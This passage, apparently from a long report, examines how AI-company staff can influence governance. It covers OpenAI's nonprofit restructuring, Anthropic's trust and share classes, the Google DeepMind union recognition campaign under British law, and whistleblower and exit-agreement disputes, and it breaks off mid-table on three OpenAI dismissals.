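On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The attorneys general probably influenced this decision most. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the decision to "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. Jennings's office has an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI also cited its discussions with the two offices when it announced the decision.

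Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, six months before the former employees went to court. She and Bonta could have sued to stop the restructuring, whereas the former employees could only argue against it. The former employees offered first-hand evidence of what OpenAI had promised its staff, though nobody has shown that this changed the officials' minds. Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI another reason to choose a structure it could defend, but no verdict forced the change, because the case had not yet gone to trial. Current employees ran no public campaign against the plan.

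The attorneys general then negotiated the details until October 2025. Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the letters, compares the old structure, the first plan and the result in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | Before the restructuring | First plan, December 2024 | Result, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Controlled its management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints its directors and approves safety and security decisions |
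| Whether the mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Over the company, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Over the nonprofit's use of its powers and 20 concessions by OpenAI |
| Whether the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers and its choice of directors |
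| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly between 9 and 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a right to more shares if the price rises at least tenfold |

The coalition thought the result still contradicted OpenAI's charitable mission but was much better than the first plan. It regretted that the duty to put the mission first did not explicitly cover other matters, such as lobbying. A year later, employees who objected to OpenAI's lobbying therefore could not rely on that duty.

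### What the OpenAI Foundation can stop

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It can overrule management on a particular model mainly through its Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend the company's board meetings but is not allowed to be a company director.

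Critics doubted that the Foundation would use these powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later gave some evidence to the contrary, testifying at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said management hadn't resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

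The delays show that the committee can slow a release when management agrees, but not what would happen if management refused. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement. The Foundation may find it hard to force management to comply, because those directors would have to overrule decisions they had helped to make or supervise. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had their own staff to help oversee the company. It also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the security failures that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

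In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as the second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, and put him on the safety committee. The agreement required a second such director by late October. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so safety researchers there may find him easier to approach than a director from outside the field. But he does not represent them, and employees had no vote on his appointment.

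The agreement gives the Foundation access to the company's employees when it reasonably needs their help, but it gives employees no right to bring a concern to the safety committee. Most of the company's directors must be independent, so they cannot be employees or managers. An employee could take one of the remaining seats only if the Foundation appointed them.

OpenAI is expected to sell shares to the public, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers after the sale. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before giving up its sole right to appoint directors. Staff who opposed the change could then write to the attorney general, if they heard about it in time.

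### Anthropic's trust and its employee votes

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three outside lawyers who advised the company, describes them as experts in AI and ethics. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so staff have no vote on who joins. In January 2026 the Trust added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026).

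According to Anthropic, the Trust's directors became a majority of the board when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. They could then have dismissed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, if they all agreed. But by October 2026 they had lost that majority because one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three Trust directors and three others: Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected. Until the Trust filled the seat, its directors needed support from at least one of the other three to win a vote, and Dario Amodei could break ties.

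Shareholders can also weaken the Trust. Anthropic expected most changes to the Trust's design to need the trustees' agreement, but it included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders make changes without that agreement. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so outsiders, and presumably most staff, cannot check how large the majority must be.

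Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public adds two more groups of voters. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, provides for a single Class F share owned by a company that the seven co-founders control. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Ordinary shares would not have given the founders this control. Amodei reportedly owns only about 2 per cent of Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*).

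Employees other than the co-founders will receive Class E shares, which pay nothing but carry votes on "certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they could matter a great deal. On his reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together.

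If he is right, and the founders can't defeat the Trust alone, staff could help them do it or protect the Trust by withholding their votes. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to bring back their chief executive, whereas Anthropic's staff might be able to support theirs by voting. The votes would be much less useful to employees who opposed the founders, for example over a military contract or the release of a model. Those employees would still have to persuade the Trust's directors, and they have no formal right to a hearing.

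### Alphabet's founders and DeepMind's bid for independence

Overruling management is even harder for Google employees because the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can choose the whole board of its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten and its Class C shares none, and Page and Brin own most of the Class B shares. The board can dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

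Employees and sympathetic investors have still tried shareholder proposals, motions put to a company's annual meeting. In 2018 Irene Knapp, a Google engineer, presented a proposal to link executives' pay to progress on diversity. In 2019, after the organisers of the Google walkout had asked for an employee representative on the board, shareholders voted on a proposal for Alphabet to nominate one. Both proposals failed. Founders who hold 51 per cent of the votes can defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports. Most such proposals are also only requests, which the board can ignore even if they pass.

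A proposal can still help a coalition. Alphabet usually has to print it and explain why shareholders should reject it, which gives staff an official answer to quote. The vote also shows how many outside investors agree with them. But staff can add few votes themselves, because the shares Alphabet gives them are mainly Class C, which carry no votes.

After selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, its founders negotiated for years for more independence. They wanted a legal structure that would protect their work from Google's control, and one of their ideas, according to a May 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report, was a structure like those that nonprofits use. They believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. At a company retreat in Scotland in 2017, they told staff about the plan to separate from Google.

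Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to a separate structure. Demis Hassabis told staff that a board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, which made separation even less likely.

DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google already owned it and paid for its research, and in 2019 Google's parent wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. The founders could threaten to leave, but they stayed after Google raised their pay. DeepMind's other employees had no formal part in the talks, but the founders' failure left DeepMind's leaders with little power to grant what staff asked for in their 2024 letter on military contracts.

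Hassabis concluded that he could do more by earning influence inside Google than by seeking formal independence from it. OpenAI's experience in 2023 partly supports him, because its board had all the legal power it needed and still lost. But formal powers helped in 2025, when officials used the nonprofit's legal duties to make OpenAI change its plan. Hassabis's approach gave Google's staff no comparable legal duties to appeal to when the company signed its Pentagon contract.

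### What shares do to a coalition

Shares give employees a reason to care about their company's direction, but also a reason not to endanger its value. OpenAI used to limit investors' returns to 100 times their original stake, and any profits above that would have gone to the nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the restructuring removed this limit for shareholders, including employees. Staff who defended the old structure were therefore defending a rule that could have reduced their own gains.

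The Foundation has a similar conflict of interest. Its shares and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Some of that value depends on the share price rising at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this might lead the Foundation to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

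For an individual employee, though, the risk of dismissal is often a much stronger reason to stay out of a campaign over one contract than the campaign's effect on the share price. An engineer might hold $4 million of shares in a company worth $500 billion, while colleagues campaign for it to give up a $200 million contract. Even if the company's value fell by the full $200 million, the engineer would lose only $1,600. But if half of the engineer's shares had not yet vested, being dismissed for joining the campaign could cost $2 million.

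Staff have more to lose when a campaign threatens the whole company or a planned share sale. If the company's value fell by a fifth, the same engineer would lose $800,000. Long-serving researchers often have the most influence over management and usually own the most shares. Once a company's shares trade publicly, staff can sell those they own, but they can also see the price fall when a dispute reaches the news.

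Employees seldom have enough shares to win a vote. OpenAI's shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, about 90 per cent of the other votes would be needed, so employees and the other investors could not succeed without Microsoft.

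### Employees on the board

German employees can have seats on the board whether or not they own shares, under a system called codetermination. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the managers and can dismiss them. Employee representatives hold a third of the supervisory board's seats in companies with more than 500 employees in Germany, and half in those with more than 2,000. Shareholders still have the final say, because their side can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties.

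Employee seats on company boards don't seem to raise pay as much as supporters hope or reduce investment as opponents fear. The clearest evidence comes from *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining. A 1994 German reform ended the requirement for one-third employee representation at newly formed stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep it. The paper compares companies formed shortly before and after the change. It finds no effect on wages, but employee directors led companies to build up considerably more capital, such as buildings and machinery.

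*Voice at Work*, by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, found that worker representation had mostly small effects in Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers a right to seats on boards or advisory councils in companies with at least 150 employees. Productivity and company survival improved slightly, but employees were no less likely to quit. In interviews and surveys, people reported more information sharing and cooperation, but the representatives had little formal power.

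An older study, Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid's *Capital, Labor and the Firm* (2004), found that German companies with half their board seats reserved for employees traded at a 31 per cent discount to those with a third. The companies with more employee seats were also larger, however, so this comparison is less reliable than the one based on the 1994 reform. If employee seats did lower share prices, AI researchers would bear part of the loss through their own shares.

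None of these studies measured whether employee directors stop military contracts or delay dangerous products. The most likely benefit to an AI company's staff would be earlier information. An employee director at Google could have asked about the Pentagon contract before the company signed it, if management had brought it to the board. But German supervisory board members must keep confidential business information secret. Under the same rule, the Google director could have argued for stricter terms in the boardroom but could not have warned colleagues that a deal was close.

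## Unions and the Google DeepMind recognition campaign

A trade union can give employees a formal say in a company even if they have no seat on the board. Unlike a petition, a union can press a demand for years because it keeps its members, funds and paid officials between disputes. Since February 2026, British law has protected employees who join lawful industrial action from unfair dismissal, however long the action lasts, according to the government guide *Trade union requirements*.

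A union can also win the right to negotiate through recognition. An employer recognises a union when it accepts, voluntarily or because the law requires it, that the union bargains for a defined group of staff, known as the bargaining unit. Google's leaders could leave a petition unanswered, but an employer has to bargain with a union it recognises. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters have been trying to win recognition since 2025.

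### From the weapons pledge to the arbitration committee

The campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped the promise in its AI principles not to build weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. Two anonymous organisers told Steinhorn, in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), that much of the early energy came from anger over the Israeli military's use of the technology in Gaza. They had taken some inspiration from Serbia's student protesters, who avoided having a leader. Managers have no obvious person to dismiss or buy off when a campaign has no public leader.

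The staff are working with two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for technology workers. The same unions had already tried to organise Google's British staff more widely. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* attributes that earlier effort to the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and worries about pay and grievance procedures. Those are ordinary union concerns, but the DeepMind staff mainly object to how their employer uses their work, which is much harder to bring within British bargaining law.

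In early May 2026, CWU members at DeepMind voted 98 per cent in favour of seeking recognition. The union did not say how many people voted, and all of them had already chosen to join it, so the result is weak evidence of their colleagues' views. Fortune (2026) pointed out that DeepMind's general staff had not held a vote.

The unions wrote to Google on 5 May and gave it ten working days to recognise them or agree to mediated talks, Computer Weekly reported. On 19 May, the last of the ten days, Google declined to recognise the unions for bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday", in the words of a spokesperson quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). But it offered to negotiate through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. The offer opened an extendable period of 20 working days for talks and delayed any attempt to force recognition,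 according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to its human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who didn't. Both accounts could be true, since Google could have attended every meeting without being willing to concede anything.

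On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides disputes over recognition in Britain.

### What the staff want

The organisers have made several demands, which differ a good deal in how much Google would have to give up:

- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for employees to refuse projects on moral grounds, especially technology that would help armies automate killing or governments carry out surveillance
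- Google's withdrawal from its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries
- "a say in how AI is developed and deployed", as the organisers put it in an email to all UK staff

The first two appear in the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) and resemble parts of Alex Turner's proposal to Google.

A right to refuse could be more durable if the union won it. Google rewrote its AI principles without asking anyone, but an employer generally needs employees' agreement to change a term in their contracts, and each employee could enforce that term in court. An ethics body would be less secure, because British law presumes that an agreement between a union and an employer is not legally binding unless it includes a written statement that it is. The union would have to insist on that statement or rely on Google to keep to the agreement.

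### Where the case stands

On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote that staff would vote "soon" and that the union would represent 1,200 people if it won. Bot Mutiny's article of 14 November puts the number at roughly 1,000, all in product-focused roles. It gives no date for the ballot, which the organisers hoped would take place in the coming months. Neither source reports that the committee has ordered a ballot. Most likely, the application was still pending in early December and the organisers expected it to succeed.

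The two figures may describe different groups. Steinhorn refers to a 1,200-person office, while the application may cover only some of the jobs there. The final number will depend on which jobs the two sides agree to include or, if they can't agree, on the committee's decision.

A dispute over the bargaining unit can hold up a campaign. The same branch of the CWU is seeking recognition for British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia. The two sides could not agree on how to treat managers, so the committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to rule by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). A similar dispute could easily arise at DeepMind over research leads who also manage people.

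### How British recognition works

*Statutory Recognition*, the committee's guide for applications received since 30 October 2026, sets out the procedure. The time limits are in working days, and the committee can extend most of them.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The union asks the employer for recognition in writing | 10 days to reply |
| Talks | An employer that refuses may offer to negotiate | 20 days |
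| Acceptance | A panel of three decides whether the application is valid | 10 days |
| Bargaining unit | The two sides try to agree which jobs to include, and the panel decides if they can't | 20 days, then 10 |
| Test of support | The panel checks how many of the staff are union members | None stated |
| Ballot | The panel gives notice of a secret vote and appoints an independent person to run it | 10 days' notice, then 20 to hold the vote |
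| Bargaining method | The two sides try to agree how they will negotiate, and the panel decides if they can't | 30 days, then 20 |

If both sides used all the time allowed after the 12 November application, DeepMind's staff would vote in late February 2027. The vote would come sooner if the two sides agreed on the bargaining unit, and later if there were a hearing or an extension.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it easier for unions to win recognition. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Annual Report 2025-26* describes the act's changes to the committee's legal framework as the first in over two decades. Before April 2026, a union had to show at the start that most of the staff would probably support recognition, which is why Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, from the earlier campaign, asked employees who were not members to sign. A union no longer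 needs such evidence, according to the committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*.

The union still needs at least 10 per cent of the bargaining unit as members before the panel can accept an application. Ministers can lower this threshold to as little as 2 per cent, but it stays at 10 per cent until they make new regulations, the law firm Osborne Clarke notes. If more than half of the unit are members, the panel normally grants recognition without a vote. It must still hold one if it thinks a vote would help relations at the company, or if it has good reason to doubt that many of the members want the union to bargain for them.

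The union now needs only a majority of the votes cast in a ballot. The old rules also required at least 40 per cent of the whole unit to vote in favour.

Suppose the unit at DeepMind has 1,000 people. The unions would need 100 members to have their application accepted, and 501 for a majority. If they had 300 members, the staff would vote. If 260 people voted for recognition and 240 against, the unions would win. Before the change they would have lost, because they would have needed 400 votes in favour.

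But a union that wins with the votes of a quarter of the staff can't credibly threaten to stop the company's work. Management would have to meet it but could still expect most employees to ignore a strike call. The organisers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half of the office would vote. The law does not require this, but it would strengthen their position afterwards.

### Secrecy, access and a three-year wait

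The procedure deals with some of the fears that keep people from signing petitions. Google has to give the committee a list of the staff in the unit, and the unions may have to supply a list of their members. An official compares the two and reports only the totals, so Google doesn't find out who has joined. *Trade union rights*, by the law firm Thompsons, explains that anyone recruited after the application doesn't count, so Google can't weaken the unions' support by hiring.

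Once the panel accepts an application, the union has five working days to ask for access to the staff. The government's code of practice provides for a meeting every five working days, lasting at least 45 minutes and usually held during working hours, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Trade unions*. The code also covers digital channels such as a company's intranet, which could matter more than meetings at a company where staff communicate mainly by internal chat.

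From that point, neither side may try to influence the result by dismissing or threatening people or offering them money for their votes. A union that complains of such conduct no longer has to show that the conduct was likely to change anyone's vote. The committee can order the employer to put things right or hold a new ballot. If the employer ignores the order, the committee can grant recognition without a vote.

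Unions also gained a more general right of access to workplaces at the end of October 2026. Telecompaper's *Google signs worker access agreement with UK union Prospect* describes this right as letting them communicate with workers who don't belong to a union. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that, days later, Google agreed to let Prospect, a different union, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross in London. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) also covers the deal.

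Prospect's agreement lets it talk to staff but doesn't oblige Google to bargain with it. The difference matters to the other two unions because the committee would have to reject their application if Google had already recognised another independent union for even one person in their proposed unit.

The unions also have to time their application carefully, because once the panel accepts it, the same union generally can't apply again for substantially the same group for three years, even if it withdraws the application. A narrow defeat at DeepMind could therefore keep the unions out of the legal process until about 2030. The panel also has to check whether any earlier application triggers this rule. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records one by the same two unions at Google UK Limited, which would block them only if the committee had accepted it and it covered substantially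 the same staff.

### What Google would have to discuss

By law, recognition ordered by the committee gives a union the right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and requires the employer to consult it about training. Bargaining over anything else requires the employer's agreement. According to the organisers, Google argues that staff could not use such recognition to negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on.

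Google is largely right about this. It could lose the ballot, negotiate over holidays in good faith, and never discuss the Pentagon. If the committee has to specify how the two sides will bargain, a court can order Google to follow that method, but the method only governs how they negotiate and can't require Google to accept a proposal.

The unions could still offer to accept a smaller pay rise if Google set up an ethics body. A company with highly paid researchers might prefer that to a larger rise. But Google could refuse to consider the exchange, and some members may have joined the unions mainly for better pay.

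They could also strike, which in Britain doesn't require recognition, but a lawful strike must concern a trade dispute, one mainly about matters such as employment terms, discipline or how the employer allocates work. The Court of Appeal considered a moral protest in 1977, after BBC technicians threatened to block the broadcast of football's FA Cup final to South Africa because of apartheid. It held that this wasn't a trade dispute. One of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that it might have been if the union had asked for a contract term excusing staff from such broadcasts. In 1982 a more senior judge, Lord Cross, warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment terms just by demanding a new term.

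A right to refuse military projects looks much like the term Denning described, and it concerns work DeepMind employees may have to do. A strike to make Google cancel its Israeli contracts looks more like the BBC protest. Google could ask a court to stop an unlawful strike, and employees who went on strike anyway would lose their special protection from dismissal. The unions therefore have a legal reason to put the right to refuse first, even if many members care more about ending the contracts.

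A lawful strike could be powerful. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union campaign before resigning from DeepMind, told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini need constant maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes". She didn't think a strike was close, though. The organisers added that DeepMind is so worried about losing researchers that it has not laid anyone off in years.

But DeepMind also has about a dozen offices elsewhere in Europe and North America, and Google could move some urgent work to them. The London managers may also lack the authority to grant the largest demand, because Google's cloud business makes the sales to armies. They could more plausibly deliver an ethics body or a right to refuse within DeepMind.

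### The Alphabet Workers Union

In the United States, Google employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union, which went public in January 2021 with a little over 200 members and the backing of the Communications Workers of America, a large national union. Contractors can join as well as employees. The union has never won a company-wide vote, so Google has no duty to bargain with it as the representative of its staff as a whole.

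Without recognition, the union relies on publicity, legal complaints and help for individual members. In 2021 it filed a complaint for Shannon Wait, a contractor at a Google data centre in South Carolina whose employer had suspended her after she posted on Facebook about working conditions. She got her job back, but the union gained no say in what Google builds.

The union has won votes among small groups of contractors. In April 2023, YouTube Music workers in Texas employed by the outsourcing company Cognizant voted 41 to 0 to join. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, considered Google their joint employer and ruled in January 2024 that Google had illegally refused to bargain. Google denied that it employed them. The contract with Cognizant ended the next month, and the workers lost their jobs on the project.

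A recognised union of American AI researchers would face much the same limit as one in London. US employers must bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", a category that is broader than the British list and could well include rules on refusing assignments. They generally don't have to bargain over their choice of products or customers, though they may discuss it.

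American employees have some protection even without a union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets most private-sector workers act together for "mutual aid or protection", so two engineers who jointly complain about their hours are covered. The Act excludes supervisors, who include many of the senior people a coalition most wants to recruit.

Staff who protest about a product have a weaker claim to legal protection. During a contract dispute, technicians at a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The station dismissed them, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals. In 1978 the court ruled that the law protects workers who campaign on political questions that affect them as employees, such as the minimum wage, but not when the connection to their jobs is too remote.

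Under these rulings, engineers who say that a military contract will harm foreign civilians take a greater legal risk than those who object to being assigned to it. They would be safer if they tied the harm to their own assignment and asked for a right to refuse the work, although a court might decide that their real complaint was about the customer. Some may be separately protected as whistleblowers.

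The DeepMind organisers hope that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy their campaign. One organiser told Steinhorn that American AI workers seemed more worried about human extinction than about military contracts, but that this fear might lead them to form unions too. The organiser also said that some Anthropic employees were interested in organising because they feared that the company's structure would concentrate power. Only 3.7 per cent of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union.

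## Speech rules, dismissals and whistleblower law

Few AI employees have a union to defend them if their company punishes them for speaking up. In California, as in most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Employees who dissent therefore need to know which laws protect them and how else the company can punish them.

### How a company makes dissent expensive

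Almost everyone who joins an AI company signs a confidentiality agreement. These agreements are meant to stop competitors from copying a model's design, which could save them years of work. But they usually also cover test results, draft contracts and launch plans. A coalition needs this evidence because concerns are easy to ignore when employees can't share the facts behind them.

A non-disparagement clause goes further, because it forbids even criticism that reveals no secrets. It mostly affects people who have left, so the colleagues who stay lose their best-informed outside allies.

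A company can also use its control over shares against critics. Employees normally lose unvested shares when they leave, whatever the reason. They own their vested shares, but if the company is unlisted, they can usually sell them only when it organises a sale. Excluding a critic from the next sale can therefore hurt them almost as much as taking the shares away.

When a company restricts internal communication and access to documents, employees have more trouble finding allies and more rules they can break. If an employee opens or forwards a restricted document, the company can dismiss them for that breach without mentioning why they wanted the document. Outsiders then struggle to tell whether the company is enforcing its security rules or getting rid of a critic.

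### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who didn't sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

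On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had announced their resignations days earlier, so many people were already wondering why former staff said so little. On 18 May Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it.

On 22 May, Vox published internal documents that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity, including the power to exclude them from share sales. Altman had signed some of the documents in April 2023. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing clauses, except where the company had also promised not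 to criticise them. These changes came less than a week after Piper's first article.

OpenAI probably conceded quickly in large part because it had little to lose. By its own account, it had never used its power to cancel equity, and keeping that power would have worried recruits with other offers. The terms also affected staff who had no interest in AI safety, since all of them would leave one day. OpenAI could fix the problem by deleting a few sentences, and former employees could then check the change in their own letters. The Superalignment team's demand for computing power had none of these advantages.

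A few former employees supplied the evidence and a journalist made it public, so current staff didn't need a petition. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign mattered because people who had signed weren't allowed to explain their silence.

OpenAI's confidentiality rules stayed in place. In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that other OpenAI agreements discouraged staff from going to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy upheld employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

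### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo and twelve others published their open letter on 4 June 2024. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that day that eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signatories, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

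Their four requests applied to every frontier company.

| What the signers asked for | What companies have done |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no punishment through vested shares | OpenAI had just changed its exit terms. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce old clauses against people who raised safety concerns, and put a similar promise in its safety policy that October |
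| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic set up anonymous internal channels, which meet part of the request |
| A culture that lets staff raise risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets | Some staff at both companies criticise them openly, but without a firm guarantee |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No frontier company is known to have agreed |

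Google's public code of conduct forbids retaliation against employees who report breaches of the code, but it doesn't address the risks the signers had in mind.

Companies have been most willing to grant the requests that require them to give up the least. The last request would have let employees decide when a company's procedures had failed and its secrets should be disclosed. A company that fears theft by competitors or foreign governments has a serious reason to refuse this. The signers tried to limit the danger by accepting that staff should first use an anonymous internal process, once an adequate one existed.

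Platformer criticised the signers for offering few details of the recklessness they alleged. The lack of detail made the letter less persuasive, but the signers would have struggled to provide more because, as they complained in the letter, they couldn't disclose information.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including bias and environmental damage. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of its employees. She set conditions for complying, including that Google disclose who had reviewed the paper, and said that otherwise she would work out a date to leave. She also criticised Google's record on diversity in a message to an internal group for women in its research division.

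In early December Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that her message to the group was not how a manager should behave. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that she submitted it too late for a proper review.

More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter protesting Timnit Gebru's departure. Sundar Pichai apologised for the distrust the departure had caused and promised a review. In February 2021 Google announced new procedures for sensitive departures, but it did not offer Gebru her job back. That month it also dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files outside the company. Mitchell had been searching her own emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

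Gebru's case shows a risk in threatening to leave. She had said she would resign if Google didn't meet her conditions, and expected to negotiate, but Google treated this as a resignation and chose her last day.

### The Project Nimbus protests

Project Nimbus is the $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Employees of both companies had campaigned against it since 2021. In March 2024 Google dismissed a cloud engineer who had shouted at a company event that he refused to build technology that "empowers genocide".

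On 16 April employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees at first and about 50 in all. It said they had obstructed colleagues' work and kept others out of parts of its buildings.

The campaign called the dismissals "flagrant retaliation" and said that some of those dismissed had taken no direct part. Google denied that, and said the contract covered ordinary government work rather than military secrets or weapons. Some of the workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board that Google had punished them for lawful collective action.

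The contract continued. Sit-ins give a company an unusually easy case for dismissal, because it can cite the occupation of an office rather than an employee's opinions. A month after the dismissals, Google DeepMind staff still signed their letter against military contracts, which was a much safer form of protest.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

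OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). They disputed this on 8 October in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

| | Reason the researcher was given, by their own account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that the company was still writing |
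| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and executives and board members knew about the work |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

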